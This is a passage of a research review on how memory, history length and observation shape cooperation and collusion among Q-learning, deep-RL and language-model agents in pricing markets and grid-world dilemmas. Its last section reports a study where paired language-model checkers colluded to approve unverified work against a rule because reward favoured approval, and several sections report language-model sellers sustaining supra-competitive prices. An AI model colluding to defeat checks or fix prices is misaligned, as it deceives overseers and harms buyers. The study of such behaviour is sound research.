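A delay restricts information differently from noise, and patient sellers could in theory tolerate a long delay. Suppose both sellers in the standard test market follow grim trigger and see prices D periods late, where D is 1 in the baseline. An undercutter profits for D periods before the punishment begins. The threat of punishment still deters undercutting as long as δ^D is at least 0.39. With δ at 0.95, the delay can be as long as 18 periods.

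Q-learners should have much more trouble with even a short delay, because each update extends only one period ahead. If the state contains only prices from two or more periods ago, the price an agent charges now doesn't affect the next state, so the update for an undercut includes the immediate gain but not the loss that the undercut later causes. An agent could avoid this problem by keeping its own recent prices in the state, but its table would be larger. This prediction follows from the learning rule, and neither Eschenbaum and colleagues nor Calzolari and colleagues tested it.

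### Booms and slumps

Information about demand can also change how sellers coordinate. In Rotemberg and Saloner's 1986 theory, firms see whether demand is high or low before they set prices. Undercutting is most profitable in a boom, when there are more customers to win. Patient firms can still charge more in booms, but less patient firms have to lower their boom prices, sometimes below their slump prices, to remove the temptation to undercut.

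Ye (2025) simulated this in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* with two Q-learners that sell identical products and have no costs. The monopoly price is 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom, and the competitive price is zero in both. The sellers choose among eleven prices from 0 to 5, and they observe current demand and both sellers' prices from the last period.

With δ at 0.96, the most common result was that both sellers charged the same single price in booms and slumps. This happened in 49 percent of sessions. The price averaged 2.66 and brought in 81 percent of monopoly profit. When Ye forced one seller to undercut by the smallest possible amount and then return to its strategy, the cut was profitable 17 percent of the time in slumps and 31 percent in booms. Larger cuts also lost money on average.

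With δ at 0.76, the most common pattern was a lower price in booms (1.05 on average) than in slumps (2.11). This only loosely matches the theory, which predicts lower boom prices in this market when δ is below 0.583 and not above it. The simulated sellers charged them mostly when δ was between about 0.70 and 0.85. The sellers also enforced their prices poorly, since forced undercuts were profitable about 55 percent of the time.

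The single price at a high δ seems to depend on what the agents remembered. Their state included the last prices but not whether those prices came from a boom or a slump. To sustain one price, they had to treat only one pair of past prices as normal, while charging 2 in slumps and 4 in booms would have required two pairs. When Ye added the previous period's demand to the state, 57 percent of sessions ended with higher prices in booms. Past demand does not affect future profit in this market, so it could matter only by helping the agents to interpret past prices. However, Ye also made exploration fade more slowly in this test. The table doubled in size but exploratory moves quadrupled, so each entry got twice as many, and better learning may explain some of the change.

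Ye also varied which sellers could see current demand. These are the average profits per seller under the most common pricing pattern in each case:

| Who sees current demand | δ = 0.96 | δ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 6.92 | 3.38 |
| One seller | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| Neither seller | 7.02 | 3.63 |

Sellers earned slightly more when neither could see demand, although Ye's text says they do better when both can see it. Unequal information hurt profit much more at the lower δ, where profit was 43 percent lower than when both sellers saw demand. Ye attributes this to retaliation by the seller that cannot see a boom, which treats its rival's lower boom price as an undercut. Giving only one seller better forecasts could therefore disrupt coordination more than giving them to both or to neither.

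### Data about customers

A seller may know more about the customer than about its rival. Xu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, studied sellers that offer identical products, sort buyers into segments and set a price for each. One buyer arrives per period and is willing to pay between 5 and 20. In the main experiments, the state contains the buyer's segment but no past prices, so neither seller can punish the other.

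Xu and colleagues found that the profit gain fell from 0.737 to 0.261 when both sellers divided the same buyers into sixteen segments instead of one. Finer data removes uncertainty about what each buyer will pay, but this explains only about a quarter of the decline. The researchers isolated that effect by giving each of the sixteen kinds of buyer a separate pair of learners, whose profit gain was 0.612. The rest of the decline appeared when one learner handled all sixteen segments. The profit gain was similarly low, at 0.253, even when the buyers were identical and the segments arbitrary. The decline also persisted when the researchers adjusted exploration so that every table entry got the same expected number of random visits.

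The learning rule links the segments. After a sale, the agent adds the discounted value of the next row to the entry it has just used, and the next row belongs to the next buyer's segment. High profits in one segment therefore raise entries in all the others. If a seller is losing every sale in segment 3 but earning well in segment 7, the entry for its current price in segment 3 keeps receiving part of the value from segment 7, while the entries for prices it doesn't try don't change. The seller then has little reason to change its price in segment 3, so its rival can keep that segment.

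As a result, the sellers tended to divide the market. When there was more than one segment and buyers were identical, over 86 percent of segments each went to a single seller, though many of those segments still had low prices. The same link can preserve low prices, because profits from a few high-priced segments also raise the entries for low prices elsewhere. When there are many segments, a few high-priced ones are enough to stop the sellers from searching for higher prices in the rest.

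Better data did not guarantee a seller higher profits. When one seller distinguished sixteen segments and the other only one, the better-informed seller earned 2.10 per period and its rival earned 2.24. If each firm chose its data to maximise its own profit given the other's choice, without any agreement between them, one would use four segments and the other would use only one. Of all the combinations that Xu and colleagues tried, this was the most profitable for the sellers together and the worst for buyers.

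In a further test with identical buyers, Xu and colleagues let the agents remember the previous period's prices and segment. The profit gain was much lower than without memory, whereas in the standard test market, memoryless agents earned little more than competitive profit. The two results are compatible if high prices have different causes in the two markets. The high prices among Xu and colleagues' memoryless agents must come from the way they learn. Memory changes how agents learn and multiplies the number of table entries, so the lower profit gain could reflect poorer learning. It doesn't show that knowing past prices makes sellers compete.

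### Tables and neural networks

A neural network needs no separate entry for each state, so using one should make it easier to separate the effect of information from the effect of table size. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared Q-learning with two neural-network methods: the deep Q-network, which Zai and Berry used for wireless providers, and proximal policy optimisation, one of the methods in Frick's experiments.

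In the standard test market with fifteen prices, the average profit gain was about 0.6 for Q-learning, 0.1 for deep Q-networks and close to zero for proximal policy optimisation. Deng and colleagues also found that the prices of table-based Q-learners varied considerably with the information in their state. Agents whose prices end up near the competitive level have little coordination for a change in that information to disrupt. A smaller response to such a change would therefore not show that a method coordinates reliably whatever it observes.

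Other results with the same methods make it hard to generalise. Frick's agents, trained with proximal policy optimisation, charged high prices that did not depend on past prices, whereas Zai and Berry's deep Q-networks charged more when they observed a longer history. A designer therefore cannot tell from the list of inputs alone whether a trained agent uses them.

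## What do these choices do in simulated worlds with space and movement?

In a pricing game, a seller can cooperate in one move by charging the high price. An agent in a simulated world can only step, turn, stand still or use a tool, so no single move counts as cooperating. To harvest a shared resource with restraint, it must combine hundreds of small moves while seeing only part of the map. Its action space and view therefore affect both whether it can learn to cooperate and whether it benefits from cooperating.

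### When a world is a dilemma

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the founding study, sorted whole policies, or strategies, into cooperative and defecting ones. With two players, four average returns matter:

- R, what each player earns if both cooperate
- P, what each earns if both defect
- T, what a defector earns against a cooperator
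- S, what that cooperator earns

The world is a *sequential social dilemma* if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if agents have at least one temptation to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Harrington's booksellers face both, with R = 4, P = 2, T = 6 and S = 1.

In a simulated world, researchers have to measure the payoffs for cooperating and defecting. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents under conditions that produced peaceful behaviour and others under conditions that produced aggression, then matched them against each other and averaged the rewards. Because aggression is a matter of degree, researchers partly choose where to draw the line between cooperating and defecting.

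For larger groups, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares the average returns of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperators changes. In its version of Clean Up, players earn apples, which grow only if someone cleans a river. Cleaning itself earns nothing. It takes at least three cooperators to make apples grow, and once enough players clean, a player earns more by leaving the work to them, so the incentive to defect is greed. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) applies the same test to language-model agents.

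### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games on a grid. Their agents had eight moves, saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and learned with deep Q-networks.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, which reappear after a delay. Either player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set time. Firing earns no direct reward, but the remaining player can collect all the apples while the other is gone. Leibo and colleagues treated frequent firing as defection.

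In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Here defection means hunting alone. The researchers varied features of both the games and the agents:

| Change | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcer apples | More firing | Not applicable |
| Longer removal after a hit | More firing | Not applicable |
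| Larger bonus for joint capture | Not applicable | Less lone hunting |
| Larger capture radius | Not applicable | Less lone hunting |
| More weight on future rewards | More firing | More lone hunting |
| Ten times more stored experience | Less firing | Less lone hunting |
| Larger neural network | More firing | Less lone hunting |

In Gathering, patient agents have more reason to fire at a rival, because aiming takes time now but brings more apples later. This is the reverse of the effect patience usually has in pricing experiments. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents did not learn to fire, because one player couldn't collect them all.

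More stored experience gives an agent more examples of another agent's behaviour to learn from. Leibo and colleagues suggest that these examples help players in Gathering dodge the beam more than aim it, and help wolves coordinate.

A larger network had opposite effects in the two games because it favoured the more complicated behaviour in each. A player can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but must track the rival to hit it. A wolf can hunt alone without considering its partner, but both wolves must arrive together for a joint hunt. A designer therefore can't assume that a smaller network will always have the same effect on cooperation. In a market, a small network might prevent sellers from learning to retaliate, but they could still charge a constant high price, as some of Frick's agents did.

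### A beam that removes rivals

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when agents lose an action. In its commons game, apples grow back faster near other apples. An empty spot has a 10 percent chance per step of growing a new apple when more than four apples are nearby, and a 1 percent chance when one or two are. With none nearby, the spot stays empty until the end of the episode (one play-through of about 1,000 steps).

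Each agent also has a beam that removes anyone it hits for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly. Over training, the group went through three phases:

1. For about 900 episodes, agents moved almost at random at first and gradually learned to find apples. They rarely used the beam, and plenty of apples remained.
2. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
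3. From about episode 1,500, they learned to remove rivals when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too. The harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended. The beam had preserved the apples by reducing the number of agents harvesting at once, without any agent learning restraint towards the others. For example, if twelve agents were each hit once every 100 steps, on average three would be absent at any moment.

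The beam also affected who got the apples. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire it. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small area. There it had the same incentive as a sole owner, since any apples it left would help grow more for itself. It harvested sustainably and earned more than the other eleven, which mostly exhausted the rest of the map.

When every agent had a beam, inequality was higher on maps where walls left each region with a single entrance, because an agent could defend such a region more easily. When one region was also richer in apples, the first agent to learn to exclude others stayed ahead for the rest of training.

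Late in training, an agent got a higher return from firing than from not firing, whatever the others did, so self-interest would lead all of them to fire. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not fire. A designer who adds such an action may save the resource but still leave the group with more conflict than is best for it.

Later studies use the same kind of beam with different consequences, so their results are hard to compare. In SocialJax and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit sends the target to a starting point elsewhere on the map. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50, in a game where an apple is worth 1.

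### Punishment that costs the punisher

With fines like these, agents can lose far more through conflict than the resource is worth. Mohamed and colleagues trained one group of seven agents with a penalty for earning more or less than the others, which gave an agent that was behind a reason to fire at those ahead. The group's average total was −1,935 points, compared with 211 for agents without the penalty. The results varied widely between runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −6,500 to 2,600.

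Even well-aimed punishment may not last. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that when agents could pay to reward or punish each other, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. They explain this with a ten-player public project. Contributing costs a player 1 and adds 3 to a pot that participants share equally, so when all ten take part, a contributor gets back only 0.3 from its own contribution. Some contributors also pay 0.35 per defector to impose a fine of 2. With three defectors, each punisher earns 1.05 less than a contributor that doesn't punish. Agents therefore learn to stop punishing, and defection returns.

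Dong and colleagues addressed this problem by training agents that behave alike in the game to also give similar punishments and rewards. This made cooperation stable in their tests. The problem doesn't arise between two sellers, because only the undercut seller can respond.

More cooperation also doesn't always mean higher rewards. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compared punishment by an agent's own partner with punishment by agents outside the interaction. Punishment by outsiders produced more cooperation, but punishment by partners led to significantly higher total rewards for the population.

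### How much of the map an agent sees

Researchers have mostly chosen the size of the view by convention. Leibo and colleagues used a window of 16 by 21 squares, Perolat and colleagues used about 20 by 21, and Guo and colleagues used 11 by 11 in all nine of their games. None of them varied the size. The list of eight moves has also become standard, and *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses a very similar one. In both 2017 studies, agents chose each move from their current view alone, which corresponds to a memory length of 0. Neither tested agents that see several past views at once.

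Mohamed and colleagues did vary the view and added memory. Five agents played Clean Up on a map of 25 by 18 squares, seeing either all of it or a window of 15 by 15. Some agents with the small window also had a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier observations from one step to the next. The table shows the apples that each group collected per episode:

| What the agents learn from | Whole map | Small window | Small window with memory |
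|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward and estimates of others' gains | 1,286 | about 1,280 | 1,725 |
| Own reward and others' true rewards | 1,530 | about 1,900 | 2,196 |
| Own reward and a penalty for inequality | 1,353 | 0 | about 400 |

The smaller view destroyed cooperation in the third group but didn't harm the first two. Agents in the third group judged how well others were doing partly by a *look-ahead*, an estimate of what each was about to earn. With the smaller view, this estimate had to be made for parts of the map that looked unfamiliar, and the agents responded to inequality that did not exist. Without the look-ahead, they collected 111 apples. Adding the look-ahead to agents that knew the others' true rewards also reduced their harvest to zero.

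These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the view. Mohamed and colleagues retuned the small-window agents and trained them for seven million steps instead of five million. The agents also received each other's observations and actions during training, so the window limited the information they acted on more than the information they could learn from. The recurrent agents had larger networks and saw their own last action and reward, which could explain some of the improvement attributed to memory in the table.

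Memory did not always help. In Commons Harvest, a game like Perolat and colleagues', the agents that estimated others' gains collected 646 apples with the small window and 482 when they also had memory. Doubling the training time hardly changed the result with memory. Memory also had mixed results in the prisoner's dilemma.

A wider view can also require a larger network, just as a finer price grid requires a larger table. *SCRIMP* (2023) varied how much agents could see while finding paths without colliding, a task with no conflict of interest. Training took longer with wider views because the network had more weights to learn. For teams of up to 16 agents that could exchange messages, a wider view brought no significant benefit. In a social dilemma, the larger network could change behaviour by itself, as it did in Gathering and Wolfpack.

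Using more observations during training can also cause difficulty. Guo and colleagues tested a method that estimates future rewards from all agents' combined observations. It performed well in Clean Up, but in some other games it did worse than agents that shared rewards and learned separately. They attribute the method's unstable training to the harder learning problem.

### A signal that everyone can see

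Agents can coordinate better when they all observe a signal unrelated to the game. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) simulated a fishery without a map. Up to 64 agents each chose how hard to fish, knowing their own previous effort and catch but unable to see the fish stock or one another. In some runs, they all also saw the same number, which cycled through a fixed list.

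The signal let agents take turns. In one run with four agents and four signal values, two agents fished when the signal took its first or third value, and the other two fished when it took its second or fourth. Without the signal, all four fished all the time at about 40 percent effort.

Agents cannot reliably take turns if they choose independently, but a shared signal lets them do so without relying on chance. For example, if four agents each fish at random half the time, exactly two fish in only 37.5 percent of periods.

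Across all the settings, the signal raised the group's total earnings by 258 percent on average. A few settings where the fish stock would otherwise have collapsed probably account for much of this average, since the gain fell below 10 percent when fish were abundant. Longer cycles helped more. With 32 agents, earnings rose by 263 percent over no signal when the signal cycled through 16 values, and by 474 percent when it cycled through 48. The result depends on the learning method, because a second method failed to find sustainable strategies with or without the signal.

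This is a cleaner test of observation than the comparison of map views because only the input changed, not the rewards or learning method. It also suggests a solution to a problem in Escape Room, another game that Mohamed and colleagues used. At least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, to open a door that gives 10 points to each agent waiting there. The best possible total is 17. When agents were trained to share the losses over many episodes, the total fell to about 13.6 because they didn't coordinate whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with probability 0.35, so the chance that exactly three did was 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65², or 18 percent, which matched what happened. It made little difference when agents could see how far ahead or behind they had been. A shared signal could tell them whose turn it was, but Mohamed and colleagues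 did not test one.

Pricing agents that see the date have a shared signal even if they cannot see each other's prices. They could in principle use it to take turns charging the low price, but without memory they could not enforce the pattern.

### Who bears the cost

Most of these games have no equivalent of the buyers in a pricing experiment:

| Game | Who coordinates | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
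| Gathering | Nobody | The player that a rival removes |
| Wolfpack | The two wolves | The prey |
| Commons game | Nobody needs to | Players that a rival keeps out |
| Clean Up | Those who clean and those who eat | Often the cleaners, who are inside the group |
| Fishery with a signal | All the fishers | Nobody, since the price of fish is fixed |
| Harvest: Partnership | Two players who guard a room | Players outside the room |

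In Clean Up, a group can earn a high total reward while dividing the work and rewards very unequally. When Mohamed and colleagues' agents saw the whole map and learned from each other's true rewards, the two that earned least did 96 percent of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing.

Harvest: Partnership, one of the SocialJax games, comes closest to collusion against a third party. Each room of apples has two entrances, so two players must work together to keep the others out. Self-interested agents had an average return of 69, while agents that all shared one reward averaged 342. But if everyone shares the reward, excluded players lose nothing, so the higher figure isn't evidence of a successful coalition. Guo and colleagues also counted the apples left on the map, but apples can remain because everyone shows restraint or because two players have shut the others out.

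## Does a longer history make language-model agents cooperate more or less?

The agents in these simulated worlds learned over thousands of episodes, each of which adjusted the numbers that determined their behaviour. A language-model agent usually finishes training before it enters the game, and its own numbers stay fixed while it plays. It can respond to earlier rounds only because the program running the game includes them in its prompt, the text the model reads before it answers.

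The *history length* is the number of past rounds that the prompt includes. If it is 2, the prompt contains the moves and payoffs of the last two rounds and no other record of play. Some designers also let an agent write notes or plans, which the program copies into later prompts, so the agent can retain information from rounds that are no longer in the history.

Remembering a second round can multiply the size of a Q-learner's table by more than 200, but it adds only a line of text to a language model's prompt. Researchers can therefore vary the history length without giving a language-model agent more to learn, although the model may process a long prompt less reliably than a short one.

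### Seven models and four games

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested histories of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. Seven openly available models played four games for up to 500 rounds, three times at each history length. All the players in a game normally ran the same model. The prompt told them to maximise their long-run total, gave a 99 percent chance of another round, and asked them to write out their reasoning before each move. The games were:

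- The prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns 200 if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. A lone defector earns 300 and its partner nothing.
- A public goods game, in which each of three players keeps a point or puts it in a pot that grows by half and is shared equally.
- The traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, 2 points pass from the higher claimant to the lower. Claiming 5 counts as cooperating.
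- A trust game, in which each player earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and one player can earn 20 by defecting alone.

Patient players have good reason to cooperate in this prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting, deters defection whenever the chance of another round is at least 50 percent.

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time with two rounds of history and 20.6 percent with 80. These are some of the cooperation rates, in percent:

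| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
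| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With two or more rounds of history, the other 10 combinations mostly stayed at or above 95 percent, though Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dipped to 90.2 percent in the trust game at ten rounds. With no history, only one of the 10 reached 95 percent, although Liu and colleagues describe them all as staying at or above that level at every history length. The 18 declines vary in size, and Mistral-7B fell only three points in the trust game between two rounds and 80.

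A little history was nearly always better than none. In 17 of the 18 declining combinations, cooperation peaked at a history of one to five rounds, and in nine of them at a single round. This fits the theory that players can't punish without memory, and that remembering one round is often enough. But theory doesn't predict the decline that follows, since a player with a long memory can always ignore the older rounds.

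Liu and colleagues suggest that old defections stay in view for too long. Models choose their moves partly at random, so cooperation sometimes breaks down by accident. With a two-round history, a defection drops out of the prompt after two rounds unless someone defects again. With 80 rounds, it stays there along with all the retaliation that followed. In the trust game with two rounds of history, Gemma-3-12B sometimes switched back to cooperating to break a run of defections. With 80, it wrote in round 256 that it would keep matching its partner's defections. Lengthening the history from two rounds to 80 reduced its cooperation rate from 51.2 to 9.5 percent and its average payoff from 8.59 to 5.19.

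If early accidents decide the outcome, repeated runs should differ a lot, and many did. In the public goods game with 80 rounds, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 45.8 percent of the time on average across three runs, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With this much variation, three runs are too few to give a precise average. The best current models are also more capable than those tested and might handle a long record differently.

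Liu and colleagues also gave players in the same game different history lengths. In the trust game, the player with two rounds of history cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points more often than its partner with 80. The two roles have different payoffs, and the player with the short history always had the same role, which may explain part of the gap. In the public goods game, mixing lengths usually reduced cooperation compared with giving everyone a short history. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, however, mixed groups cooperated about 90 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent when everyone had two rounds and 45.8 percent when everyone had 80.

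### Length, content and written reasoning

If long prompts simply confused the models, it wouldn't matter what the history contained. Liu and colleagues tested this in the trust game by keeping the history at 80 rounds but replacing most of it with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table compares the cooperation rates, in percent, with those for real histories:

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 2 real and 78 invented |
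|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |

All five models cooperated more with the long, mostly invented history than with two real rounds alone. A long history can therefore strengthen cooperation, but only if it records mostly cooperation. With 40 real and 40 invented rounds, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated less than 12 percent of the time.

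Invented cooperation gives a model a reason to trust its partner. This could outweigh a negative effect of the longer prompt on cooperation, so the test doesn't show that length has no effect. In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues also tried invented histories that included mutual defection in about the same proportion as the real ones. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1 percent of the time when given these mixed histories, compared with 41.8 percent when all the invented rounds were cooperative.

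In the models' written reasoning, Liu and colleagues also counted forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "reputation", and wary or backward-looking ones, such as "risk" and "pattern". At 80 rounds, forward-looking terms made up about 50 percent of the total in the combinations where cooperation held and 34 percent where it declined. But players that are cooperating will naturally write more about the benefits of cooperation, so the counts can't show whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation or results from it.

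Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent. It also rose in the three games not used in the fine-tuning, including from 34.8 to 100 percent in the trust game and from 16.6 to 95.9 percent in the traveler's dilemma.

The researchers selected these passages for their reasoning, not for the move, but 98 percent of the forward-looking ones ended in cooperation. Mistral-7B may therefore have learned cooperation more than foresight. It did learn something more general than a preference for one label, because A0 means cooperating in the public goods game but making the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. However, the transfer to the traveler's dilemma was unreliable, and in some runs the players still ended up making low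 claims.

Finally, Liu and colleagues asked the models to give only their move, with no written reasoning. In the trust game with 80 rounds, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate from 6.9 to 100 percent. Across the 28 combinations at that history length, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17, the same in seven, and lower in four. One of those four was Gemma-3-12B in the public goods game, where cooperation fell from 53 percent to zero.

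Written reasoning thus often makes the decline in cooperation worse, but the decline can happen without it. When GPT-OSS-120B didn't write out its reasoning, its cooperation in the trust game still fell from 90.6 percent with two rounds to 1.6 percent with 80. Some of the extra cooperation without written reasoning also looks like a fixed habit. Five of the seven models cooperated almost every time in the prisoner's dilemma even with no history, so they would have been easy to exploit.

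### Agents that can walk away

Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found that lengthening the history reduced cooperation even at much shorter lengths. They placed 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with every agent within a certain distance. In each of 500 steps, an agent chose a move in the game and a direction to travel, so it could move away from a defector instead of retaliating. The prompt listed up to three recent encounters with each neighbour. In the main experiment, it also gave the agent scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness.

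| Encounters remembered | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

Hishiki and colleagues' agents with no remembered encounters cooperated far more than most of Liu and colleagues' players did without a history. But the agents could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which gave them about as much information as a player with one round of history, so the two studies don't conflict on this point.

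The steeper decline after that may come from how the simulation produces defections. Half the agents started as defectors, and the program flipped 3 percent of all choices at random. Agents that remembered nothing had about 17 neighbours on average. Even if all 17 meant to cooperate, at least one would defect by accident in about 40 percent of steps. An agent without memory sees that defection only once, but an agent with memory also reads about it in later steps.

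Agents also had a reason to leave, because two defectors each lose points when they meet, while an agent with no neighbours loses nothing. Agents that remembered three encounters with each neighbour ended up scattered, with about 2.5 neighbours on average. Hishiki and colleagues argue that agents with distrustful personalities set off the collapse, which would explain why cooperation held up better in the version without assigned personalities. They ran that version only three times, compared with ten for the main experiment.

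Results are also mixed for simpler agents with fixed rules. Hishiki and colleagues cite some studies in which longer memory supported cooperation, some in which it trapped agents in cycles of punishment, and others in which an intermediate length worked best.

### Price histories and written plans

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language-model agents can also reach prices above the competitive level. The agents used a record of past prices and their own plans from earlier rounds.

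Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a similar design in the standard test market. Each seller ran a version of DeepSeek-R1 with about 32 billion parameters. Its prompt contained up to 100 rounds of its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices, along with its most recent plan. The prompt also gave the discount factor δ, but not how demand worked.

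Two sellers settled at an average price of 1.80 (a price index of about 0.73) when δ was 0.95, and at the Nash price of 1.47 when δ was zero. Collusion here means high, stable prices, so these results alone don't show that the sellers would have punished each other for undercutting.

Neither study shows how history length affects prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, Fish and colleagues compared different prompt wordings, unequal product quality and random demand. Keppo and colleagues changed what the history contained but kept its limit at 100 rounds. When one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58.

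The limit probably had little effect on how the high prices arose. Keppo and colleagues ended a run once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, which took 195 rounds on average. The prices had therefore come together by about round 95, before any round had dropped out of the prompt. Once rounds began to drop out, the plan could still carry information from them forward.

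Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner. In 20 runs of 1,000 rounds each, the two never reached stable high prices. In the final round, the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 when it hadn't. The researchers suggest that the Q-learner cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation.

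A simpler explanation is that Q-learners usually stop charging high prices when they meet any new partner, including another Q-learner, and 1,000 rounds may be too few for them to recover. The sellers also had different amounts of memory: the Q-learner's state contained one round, while the language model's prompt contained up to 100. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether memory, the type of algorithm or the change of partner prevented coordination.

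Prices averaged 2.00 with three language-model sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five. Keppo and colleagues compare all of these with the Nash price for two sellers and conclude that five sellers charged only 3 percent above the competitive level. But the demand formula gives a Nash price of about 1.31 for five sellers, and their average price was about 15 percent above that. The average of 2.00 equals the monopoly price for three sellers, though the agents may have settled on it because it is a round number.

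Training that makes agents more cooperative, like the extra training for Mistral-7B, would harm buyers if the agents set prices, but other training can help buyers. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-4o on solutions to simple economic games. When the prompt emphasised competition, the original model priced slightly above the Nash level. A version trained to be self-interested priced at the Nash level, and one trained to follow a moral rule priced well below it.

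### Deleting the record of established collusion

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what happens when agents that already collude lose their memory. Pairs of agents repeatedly checked each other's work. A rule told them to reject any work that came without complete evidence, but a message limit made complete evidence impossible to send, and the reward favoured approval. The agents colluded when both approved anyway, at the expense of anyone relying on the checks.

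Cahyono saved the history of each pair after its second joint approval, then resumed the same history under different conditions. There were 15 histories for each of three models. Agents that never received a reward never colluded. Pairs that had started colluding, however, usually continued after the reward stopped. The table shows how often both agents approved in the next five episodes, depending on what Cahyono deleted at that point:

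| Deleted from both agents' memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wiping the whole memory ended collusion in all three models, but deleting one part ended it in only one of nine cases. The same information probably appears in several parts of the memory. For instance, an agreement made in a message may also appear in the reasons for a later verdict.

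A complete wipe worked this well only because the reward had stopped. When the reward continued, DeepSeek pairs with wiped memories approved each other's work in 79 percent of the next five episodes, compared with 12 percent for GPT-6-Luna and 16 percent for Gemini.

Wiping only one agent's memory had a different effect from rematching a Q-learner. After the reward stopped, the wiped agent always followed the rule, but its partner still approved unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. The agents that kept their memory carried the habit over to a new partner.

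Cahyono also tested GPT-6-Luna with a sliding memory window on five histories. After the reward stopped, pairs with their full memory colluded in 18 of the first 25 episodes and 18 of the next 25. Pairs that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in six of the first 25 and none of the next 25. Pairs that remembered only the last two stopped at once, although those two included a joint approval. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes left the window, so unrewarded approvals apparently could not sustain it. This result is preliminary because it comes from one model and five histories.

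### Why forgetting can help or harm coordination

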